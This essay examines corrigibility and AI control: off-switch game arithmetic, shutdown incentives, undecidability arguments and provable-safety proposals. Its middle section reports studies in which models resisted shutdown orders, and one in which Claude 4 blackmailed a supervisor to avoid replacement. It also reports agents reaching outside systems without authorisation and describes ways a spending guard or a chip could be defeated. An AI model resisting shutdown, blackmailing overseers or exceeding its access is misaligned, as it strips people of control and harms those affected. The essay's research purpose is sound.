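In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues looked for a goal that would give a robot a positive reason to keep its off switch working. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off.

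Suppose the robot thinks its proposed action has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20. A perfect judge would allow the action in the first case and stop it in the second.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 8 |

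Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person judging the action is rational, deferring is never worse than the other choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the switch instead stopped the robot at random half the time, the robot would learn nothing from it. Waiting would then be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to act.

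Real judges make mistakes. If the person errs with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This exceeds the 4 from acting only when e is below one third. The limit also depends on how confident the robot is. If it puts the probability that the action is good at q, and q is high enough for acting to beat switching off, it will defer only when e is below 2(1 − q)/(2 − q).

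| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human error rate below which it defers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% |

A system that trusts its own judgement much more than ours would therefore bypass us to try to help. This is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that should not let an unaccompanied toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. But the robot relies on its own estimates of its confidence and our error rate, so an overconfident robot disables the switch as readily as a well-informed one.

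Human error rates could easily be high enough to matter. Suppose the person in the worked example errs as often as participants did in the confirmation bias experiment, about 62 per cent of the time when the model was wrong and 17 per cent when it was right. Deferring is then worth about 4.1, barely more than acting. The participants were answering exam questions, which is different from supervising a robot, so the figure is only an illustration.

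The original model gives a more favourable picture of human judgment, because the human in it makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under one setting of the model's formula, she blocks the good action 27 per cent of the time but allows the more serious bad action only 12 per cent of the time, so deferring is worth about 5.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

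The game also assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right thing. A year earlier, Soares and co-authors had imagined a system for which this assumption fails. The system maximises people's internal satisfaction, and its designers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. It might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

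### Corrigibility and the price of an off switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction, modification and shutdown without resisting. Such a system must also not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new system it builds must be corrigible too.

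The paper "Corrigibility" simplifies the problem by studying an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should not try to prevent or cause the press. Until someone presses it, the agent should do its normal job as well as possible. Any other agents it creates should also obey the button.

An agent could be rewarded for shutting down, but the right size of the reward is hard to set. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for finishing a job, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button before it finishes. The robot can give up 1 unit of reward to either block the button or trick the programmers into pressing it. Its expected reward depends on how much it gets for shutting down.

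| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Trick someone into pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9 | 14 |

The robot blocks the button if the reward is too low and tries to get someone to press it if the reward is too high, perhaps by doing something alarming if that is easiest. In this example, it does neither if the reward is between about 6.7 and 11.4. But if manipulating people lowers the robot's payoff by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.7 and 10.1, and a more capable system would presumably find ways to manipulate people with less loss to itself. The right reward also changes with the value of the job. If the job becomes worth 20 while the reward stays at 10, the robot again has a reason to block the button.

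Penalising an agent for tampering or deception doesn't remove its reason to do either. Soares and colleagues argue that a penalty only encourages the agent to look for methods its designers forgot to penalise. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

Armstrong proposed a more sophisticated reward scheme called utility indifference, which constantly adjusts the reward for shutting down to match what the agent would expect to gain if nobody pressed the button. The agent then won't give up any reward to change the chance of a press. But in the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, it won't give up any reward to preserve the shutdown mechanism either. For example, an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site won't make the machinery obey the button if doing so takes slightly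 more work.

The adjusted reward also makes the agent judge each plan only by what happens when nobody presses the button. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so it values this plan at 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. In a more serious setting, an agent might arrange for its own shutdown after every disappointing result, or do something destructive to provoke a shutdown.

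Soares and colleagues left the problem unsolved and pointed out that even "shut down" is hard to define. An agent constructing a building might endanger people if it let go of its machinery at once, but it could keep running for days if it first had to take the building down safely.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later showed that the difficulty extends beyond these rewards. As Thorstad explains, one of Thornley's theorems concerns an agent that has consistent preferences, plans by reasoning backwards from later choices, and cares about interfering with the button only for its effects. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

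Thorstad disputes the assumption that the agent doesn't care about interfering. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when asked. An artificial agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general but stop when somebody asks, either because it respects the request or because it takes the request as a sign that something is wrong. Thornley doubts that training can reliably produce an aversion to manipulating the button. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect alignment without being so indifferent to people that it ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. His reply is plausible for mild misalignment, but it offers little protection against a system whose training has gone badly wrong, which is the kind people would most need to stop.

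Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference about how long they run. Such an agent prefers better outcomes to worse ones when the running time is the same, but it has no preference between, say, any hour and any week. Having no preference is different from valuing two things equally. If you value tea and coffee equally, a penny added to the coffee will decide the matter, but if you have no preference between two very different careers, a penny added to one salary won't. Thornley's agents should therefore have no reason to give up even a little to avoid shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences of this general kind, starting from a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a person who may tell it to shut down.

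In 2026, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents on small grids where they could collect coins and press a button that extended the run. The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly an agent divided its runs among the possible lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 bit and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47 bits. They measured usefulness by comparing the number of coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

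Thorstad calls the resulting loss of performance a safety tax. If an agent can collect one coin in a short run or nine in a longer one, a perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages five coins, while an ordinary agent collects nine. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score because the measure compares it only with runs of the same length. If the longer run had ninety coins instead, the neutral agent would behave the same way but lose much more.

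Some of that tax is unavoidable, since an agent that never seeks to extend its run must forgo whatever it could gain by doing so. But a robot that never tried to recharge its battery would be a nuisance, so designers would have to distinguish a flat battery from a shutdown. The proposal also covers only part of corrigibility. An agent that doesn't care how long it runs could still resist changes to its goals, because those changes affect what it achieves in a run of any length.

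### What tests of current models have found

Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and others gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

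The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. When the researchers made clear that Grok 4 should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its work, the figure fell only to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when they told the model that this instruction took priority over everything else.

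Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by also telling them how to comply, which was to keep requesting the next problem. The resistance did not return when the instructions said that a newer system would replace the model. In another version, the shutdown request came only after the model had handed in its answers, and the models again complied every time. A strong survival drive would probably have caused resistance in at least one of these versions.

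*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested newer models in more varied situations. The researchers inserted a shutdown request into partial records of software work and noted how the model responded. The records came from two standard programming tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of developers' real conversations with AI. The six kinds of request included a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer and a warning that the computing budget was almost gone. Testing seven models on 50 tasks from each source, with each kind of request inserted at ten points, produced 63,000 trials.

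A model that receives an unexpected order to stop has a legitimate reason to doubt it, because an outsider might have planted it. The researchers therefore gave the models a tool to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's signature. With this tool, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The results were very different in smaller experiments without the tool, and in a separate test in which the researchers hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results.

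| Model, on Terminal-Bench tasks | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
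| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, stopped every time on Terminal-Bench when it could check the signature but often carried on when it couldn't. It also ignored almost every planted request. This looks more like caution about who is giving orders than opposition to shutdown. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for both genuine and planted requests, so its good record on genuine requests partly reflects a tendency to stop regardless of who asks.

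These tests measure only part of corrigibility. Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' proposed commands and counted a model as compliant if it chose to stop in its reply, so the score did not depend on whether a real process ended. They also gave the models no chance to prevent a request to stop, so a model that manipulates its operator into never asking would have had a perfect score.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the probability that each record was an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 0.95 or higher for records based on the two programming tests and 0.79 for those based on real conversations, which was close to the average for genuine conversations. Models failed to comply in both settings, so artificial scenarios alone don't explain the failures.

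### Three readings of the resistance

Confusing instructions clearly explain many of the failures. In Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for carrying on was doubt that the request was genuine. This accounted for 39 per cent of failures and came mostly from Qwen. In nearly a fifth of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop without asking for more time but chose the command for postponing the shutdown. The earlier maths experiments also show that a clearer order can remove most of the resistance.

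But some models carried on after checking the signature and finding it genuine. On SWE-chat this accounted for 61 per cent of failures, or roughly 180 responses out of 21,000. The models often mentioned unfinished work in their explanations. Kimi confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a completed repair. In another case, Kimi was told that the budget was nearly exhausted and that it should stop, and it wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Developers reward models for finishing tasks, so a learned habit of task completion explains these cases well. However, a model's stated reason may not be the cause of its behaviour, and the models gave no reason for about half of the failures on SWE-bench.

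The best evidence for a more lasting aim comes from an experiment that Aengus Lynch and others at Anthropic and elsewhere ran in 2025. Claude 4 read fictional company emails that revealed a plan to shut it down at 5 p.m. and an affair involving the supervisor responsible. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one variation, the researchers gave models no explicit goal and described the replacement system as having the same priorities, yet most still resorted to blackmail. Task completion doesn't explain this very well. The researchers could not tell how much of the blackmail was due to a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the scenario.

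Other experiments show that prompts and training can encourage such behaviour. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) found that models made more risky choices when prompts emphasised the importance of their task, their own value or long-term interests. This happened in every model tested, but prompts describing what the world will lose if a model shuts down may create the motive they are meant to reveal. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports on models that researchers deliberately trained on short examples to value their continued operation, then tested in 36 longer conversations. One model openly argued for its own continuation without refusing or deceiving anyone. Training can therefore instil self-preservation, but this experiment doesn't show that ordinary training does.

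*Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts companies' disclosures in the summer of 2026 that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. METR investigated OpenAI's July incident and judged that the agents involved seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. That motive fits the pursuit of a task much better than a lasting wish to survive, though the difference would matter little to the organisations affected.

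For current models, unclear instructions and a learned tendency to finish tasks together explain most of what researchers have observed. Nobody has ruled out a lasting aim, partly because most of the tests give the model a task and so can't distinguish such an aim from the learned tendency. The results partly support both LeCun and Omohundro. Clear instructions usually work, as LeCun would expect. But a model that delays a shutdown to finish its work is doing what Omohundro predicted a chess robot would do, and it needs no survival instinct to do so.

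Resistance to shutdown would be more worrying if instructions stopped preventing it. If people can tell a more capable system to put stopping ahead of its task, they can fix resistance when they find it. But an instruction to allow shutdown doesn't cover every other way a system could avoid interference, such as withholding information that would lead someone to shut it down. Companies will also train future systems on much longer tasks, where an interruption would lose more of the result.

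### Whether an aligned system would need an off switch

If people could build a superintelligence that reliably pursued their goals, an off switch might seem unnecessary, or even harmful if someone used it at the wrong moment. A toddler in a self-driving car, for example, is better off without one. On this view, researchers should focus on alignment, because people will eventually be too slow and too ignorant to improve on the system's decisions.

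Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a robot that knows a person's values exactly might lack a crucial fact that the person knows, and so choose something she can see will be disastrous. This is a good reason for today's systems to accept correction, but it weakens as a system comes to know more than people do about nearly everything.

A better reply is that people would have to know the system was aligned before they gave up the ability to correct it. Soares and colleagues describe a system that has the wrong goal but understands what its programmers intended. Such a system might pursue the intended goal only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction. If people are 90 per cent confident that a system is aligned, and a deceptive system would pass all the same tests, they should still be 90 per cent confident after a thousand successful tests. Methods that examine a model's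 internal workings might distinguish an aligned system from a deceptive one, but researchers would need to show that these methods work on systems far more capable than the researchers are.

The remaining 10 per cent is the chance of a mistake, which people could repair if the system accepts correction but which would otherwise be permanent. Even a correct judgement about alignment might not stay correct, because the system could change as it learned or built successors, and people could change their minds about what they wanted.

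Correctability creates its own risk, because a system that obeys whoever holds its controls will also obey thieves or a tyrant, whom a well-aligned system would refuse. The planted shutdown requests are a small example of this conflict, since the models that stopped most reliably for their operators tended to be the easiest for an outsider to stop. A signature check helps against outsiders, but not against a legitimate owner with bad intentions. Willingness to accept shutdown also helps little if people have come to depend on the system too heavily to shut it down.

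*Who Can Say No?* reports that Anthropic's rules already forbid its models to resist shutdown. It also reports that Microsoft published a draft code in September 2026 that forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. But if a model learned the rule about correction badly, its developers would have to correct the same disposition that makes it accept correction.

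## What mathematics can show about permanent control

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every situation a model will encounter, including those nobody has thought of, while tests can cover only some. Some researchers use mathematics to argue that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence, while others argue that proof is the only way to guarantee it. Both arguments depend on what one program can determine about another.

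### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten and stops will obviously finish, and one that keeps printing the same word with no stopping rule obviously won't. Other cases are much harder. For example, a program could check each even number from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. If he was right, the program runs forever, so working out whether it stops would settle his conjecture.

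Solving the halting problem requires a single procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program would stop on that input. Running the program isn't enough, because a program still running after a billion steps may stop at the next step or never. Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

His proof works by contradiction. Suppose somebody has written such a procedure, H. A program is a piece of text, so it can be given its own text as input. We can then use H to write a program C that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. If H reports that it stops, C loops forever. If H reports that it doesn't, C stops. When C is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H reports about it, so H is wrong about at least one program.

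### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this result to AI. It considers a program that runs another program, T, and then runs a routine that harms people. T only computes and has no connection to the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone by itself. The combined program therefore does harm if and only if T stops.

If T is the Goldbach program, a perfect harm-checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to determine whether the combination is dangerous. T could be any program, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem, and Turing showed that this is impossible. So no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people.

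To apply their argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program that any computer can run, that its input is the state of the world, and that its instructions include at least one that harms people. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the perfect harm-checker, so no program can carry it out.

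The proof doesn't depend on what "harm" means. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a similar result for every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the core of the argument is therefore not new. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves use Rice's theorem to conclude that no general procedure could even recognise a superintelligent program.

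### What the proof leaves open

The theorem is about a procedure that must work for all possible programs, but an owner wants to know about one particular program. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and ends, whose behavior anyone can predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but some statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, have been proved.

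Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers, very small programs that write as much as possible before stopping, to illustrate how hard particular cases can get. These programs run on Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. When the paper was published, the best known machine with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case, confirmed that the best known machine was the best possible, and checked the whole proof by computer. Six-state machines are much harder, because whether one of them stops depends on a problem that resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved question about whole numbers.

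A checker can also be safe without being right about every program, if it approves only those it can prove harmless within a time limit. Linux checks small programs that users load into its core in roughly this way, so it rejects some harmless ones. Attackers have got past this checker by exploiting bugs in it, which are a serious problem but unrelated to the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues don't count such a cautious checker as containment, because their definition requires a checker to let every harmless program run. Owners could reasonably settle for less. In the published article, they concede that approximate checking might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero. The preprint that Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) circulated under the same title lacks this concession. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker whose only errors are refusals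 of harmless programs, though one that refused nearly everything would be useless.

The theorem also concerns prediction, whereas much practical control is intervention. In the proof, harm is a single labelled instruction, so a computer that blocked that instruction would prevent the harm without predicting anything. Real harm is harder to block because it has no label, and an email that ruins someone may look like any other email.

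The proof applies to any machine that can run any program, however unintelligent, and an ordinary phone can do that if it has enough memory. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app won't eventually lead to nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubt that people could justifiably be as confident about a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what a superintelligence might do, and the theorem doesn't strengthen it. According to Yuan (2021), Alfonseca thinks full control of human-level AI is impossible too, and asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Presumably nobody can, and societies have managed with partial control of people.

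CSER also objects that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that any system able to help with epidemics or climate change would have to be fully general. CSER replies that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, and that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program but normally chooses ones with a purpose. CSER seems right that such a design is possible in principle, but developers are moving away from it, since today's AI agents routinely write and run new programs. CSER accepts that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice, and considers this a major source of risk.

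### Yampolskiy's wider argument

Yampolskiy draws on results like these to argue that people cannot keep permanent control of advanced AI. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and accepts that some easy cases are solvable. For example, anyone can fully verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. He complains that researchers have invested in the control problem without first showing that it has a solution, and that optimists have offered personal opinions instead of proofs. The second complaint fairly describes the optimists he quotes. One of them, Baumann, put the chance of successful alignment at about 80 per cent, partly because designers have complete freedom over how they build an AI and need only one approach that works.

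Yampolskiy's own case is also only partly formal. The undecidability results are theorems, with the limits already described. He also quotes a "theorem" that nobody can keep every advanced AI in the world under control. In one proof, someone removes the verified safeguards from a program and distributes the result so widely that nobody can recall it. In the other, someone independently develops an equally capable program without safeguards and distributes that. People might well do either, as the spread of Meta's LLaMA weights suggests, but these arguments are predictions about people presented as proofs. They assume that nobody prevents the distribution and that computers are available to run the copies.

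Yampolskiy also poses a dilemma. If people stay in charge, some will give malicious or contradictory orders. If they delegate everything to the AI, as with the car that drives its passenger to the gym, they are no longer in control, however well it treats them. He concludes that neither arrangement provides both control and safety. This conclusion follows only if "safety" rules out all danger from other people, which no society has ever achieved. He defends a strict standard by saying there is no partial safety when human existence is at stake. But a 1 per cent chance of extinction is far better than a 50 per cent chance, even if neither is acceptable.

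*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises of arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. In his interview, Yampolskiy made his best-known argument, which likens permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said that guaranteeing such control would be like writing the most complex software ever made without any bugs and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. The system would also be modifying itself and could store parts of its code elsewhere in its environment, which would undermine any guarantee about its properties. He added that existential risks allow no second chance.

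Yampolskiy's comparison with a perpetual motion machine illustrates his conclusion but doesn't support it. Such a machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics, whereas nobody has found a law of nature that forbids lasting safety. His comparison with software is better, because large programs nearly always contain bugs. But people can keep control of a system that has bugs, as long as none of them causes an irreversible loss.

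Yampolskiy quotes a more general objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the problem who is very pessimistic about solving it in practice. Calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so one counterexample would refute it. According to Yudkowsky, an impossibility proof would have to show either that no AI can modify itself many times while keeping its goals stable with a low total chance of failure, or that nobody can tie its goals to the intended results with a similarly low chance of failure. The containment theorem shows neither, because it rules out only a checker that never errs.

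Writers on AI safety forums have made another impossibility argument, based on evolution, about AI machinery that maintains and reproduces itself without human help. Such machinery can sense and correct only a tiny share of the physical effects its parts have on the world, a limitation that resembles Ashby's law, but natural selection acts on all of those effects. Any effect that helps the parts survive and multiply becomes more common, whether or not anyone intended it. Because hardware can function at temperatures and pressures that would kill people, the writers conclude that the machinery will eventually make the planet uninhabitable for humans.

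A critic replied that this shows a danger but doesn't prove that permanent control is impossible. We can easily describe simple worlds in which an intelligent system keeps such pressures in check, so whether one could do so in the real world depends on the facts. Defenders answer that selection always acts on far more effects than any controller can track. But a controller doesn't need to track them all if it can control the copying. A factory that compares each new part with a fixed blueprint and destroys any that differ leaves very little variation for selection to act on. The argument would be much stronger if its defenders could estimate how quickly harmful changes would get past such checks.

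### The arithmetic of permanence

Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy's interview with one given by LeCun, who expects developers to improve AI gradually and to find countermeasures as problems appear. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, and they broadly agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures, and these differences matter greatly over long periods.

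Suppose that people have the same chance p of permanently losing control each year, independently of other years. Their chance of still being in control after n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the yearly risk of losing control, is 1 per cent, the chance of keeping control for a century is about 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, people would have to reduce p to about 0.1 per cent, and even then the chance of keeping control for a thousand years would be only about 37 per cent. Any constant risk above zero drives the chance towards zero over time, which is the soundest part of Yampolskiy's case.

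| Yearly chance of permanent loss | In control after 50 years | After 100 years | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 61% | 37% | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 95% | 90% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.1%, doubling every decade | 73% | Almost 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the risk is 1 per cent a year for ten years, then 0.5 per cent for ten years, then 0.25 per cent, and so on. These yearly risks never add up to more than 20 per cent, so the chance of avoiding all of them is about e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent. Control can therefore last indefinitely even if every year carries some risk, provided the risk falls fast enough. If the risk halved only every 50 years, the chance of control lasting indefinitely would be about 37 per cent.

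The yearly risk of losing control can also fall forever and still be too large in total for control to be permanent. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, the chance of keeping control tends to zero. But it falls extremely slowly, and is still about 87 per cent after a million years. For most purposes, control that secure would be as good as permanent.

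The risk of permanently losing control depends as much on whether people can regain control as on how often they lose it. If people lose control in 1 per cent of years but regain it nine times out of ten, the yearly chance of permanent loss is 0.1 per cent. LeCun expects developers to learn from their failures, which would make this risk fall over time. But if each more capable system brings new bugs and fewer chances to correct them, as Yampolskiy expects, the risk could stay level or rise.

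The constant-risk calculation can also mislead when people don't know the rate. Suppose a design is equally likely to be sound, with no risk at all, or flawed, with a 2 per cent risk each year. The first year's risk is 1 per cent, as before. But the chance of still being in control after a century is about 57 per cent instead of 37, and it never drops below 50, because a sound design stays sound. A proof of soundness would therefore be valuable, since it would remove a risk permanently instead of only reducing it each year.

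### Programs that carry their own proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful computers run only programs that come with a machine-checkable proof of safety. People would write the requirements, and AI could write both the program and the proof. A small checker that people understand would then verify the proof. This is a version of the cautious checker, so the halting problem doesn't rule it out.

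The plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker about 300 lines long. Even a deceptive superintelligence could not produce a valid proof of a false theorem, so people would need to trust the checker, the computer it runs on and the requirements, but not the system that wrote the proof.

For example, suppose an AI agent may spend at most $100. A guard program keeps a running total and allows a payment only if the new total would be no more than $100. The total starts at $0, and no permitted payment can take it above the limit. Unlike even a million tests, these two facts prove that the total never exceeds $100, whatever the agent tries and however many attempts it makes.

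Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that sequence. This is correct for a fully described machine, but the proof might be far too long for anyone to find, so a safe system could lack a known proof forever. Their argument is a good reason to want proofs, but it does not show that every system without a known proof will fail.

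Tegmark and Omohundro also expect programs that carry proofs to replace neural networks in powerful deployed systems, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would still discover the methods, and other tools would extract them as ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy case in which an automated tool extracted a method of addition from a network and turned it into a short program. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. Such a proof requires an exact definition of the task, which exists for addition but not for giving good advice. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that turning everything a network has learned into code might require AI so advanced that the method would arrive too late.

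They were right to expect rapid progress in automated proving. The best figure they could cite was from 2022, when a Meta system proved 82.6 per cent of Metamath's theorems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in the formal language Lean after people had translated the problems for it. Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. By January 2026, Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had together produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that apparently nobody had solved before.

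Verifying software differs from proving mathematical theorems because programs are long and their requirements are seldom as clear as a mathematical problem. Before AI could help much, researchers spent about 20 person-years proving the correctness of seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Better AI provers should reduce that work, but they can't determine what people ought to require. In November 2025, the AI prover Aristotle proved the version of another Erdős problem that appeared on a public list. Mathematicians then realised that this version was easier than one Erdős and his colleagues had published earlier, which the proof did not settle.

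### Machines that always halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can determine for every AI whether it is aligned. They propose building AI from parts with proven properties, joined in ways that preserve those properties. Their main example of such a property is halting, which means that a computation always finishes. A standard neural network halts because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, and so does a network built from such networks.

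If a machine always finishes running, a computer could in principle determine whether it is aligned. Someone would need a judge function, a program that determines whether each output is acceptable for its input, and could then test the machine on every possible input. Inputs of only 1,000 bits, shorter than most emails, give about 10³⁰¹ cases, which is too many to test, so Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the outputs instead. The judge checks each output, and the system replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless answer that people have approved in advance, so the filtered system always satisfies the judge.

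An AI agent complicates this because it runs a model in a loop and may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose forcing it into a final state after a limited number of steps. They would also allow only about 32 possible final states, few enough for human experts to examine each one. The step limit makes the agent less capable at long tasks, which are likely to account for much of its commercial value.

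Melo and colleagues say that halting doesn't guarantee alignment, since a program can do serious harm before it halts. The judge function remains the hardest part because it would have to detect every unacceptable output. If it checks outputs one at a time, it could also approve a hundred harmless-looking steps that together make up an attack.

### What a proof covers

The spending guard has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent reports a refund of $500 that never arrives. The running total drops to −500, and the guard then allows a payment of $600. The total is now exactly 100, so the proof still holds, but $600 has left the account. The guard's author proved something about the running total and assumed that the total matched the money actually spent. The agent could also bypass the guard by persuading a person to pay.

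The same difficulty arises in hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacture. Repeated use of a rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logical design would miss the attack, because the design doesn't contain the capacitor. They therefore want verified manufacturing, devices that detect tampering and a formal theory of physical attacks, all of which they list as unsolved research problems.

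Proving safety is harder still in biology. In their plan, a DNA synthesis machine would operate only with a proof of safety. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete symbolic rules that such a proof would need. Even with those rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, compares the task to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker supports verified software tools but doesn't think they can replace other work on AI safety.

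Supporters answer that AI will improve science as well as theorem proving, and that weaker methods won't be enough against stronger attackers. They also don't need to start with biology. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Guaranteeing this would make model weights harder to steal and sandboxes harder to escape, which would be worthwhile even if nobody ever defined harm.

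*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes the dependence on assumptions explicit. It defines a guaranteed safe system by three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what must not happen; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a certainty. The world model can also be incomplete, as long as it covers every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

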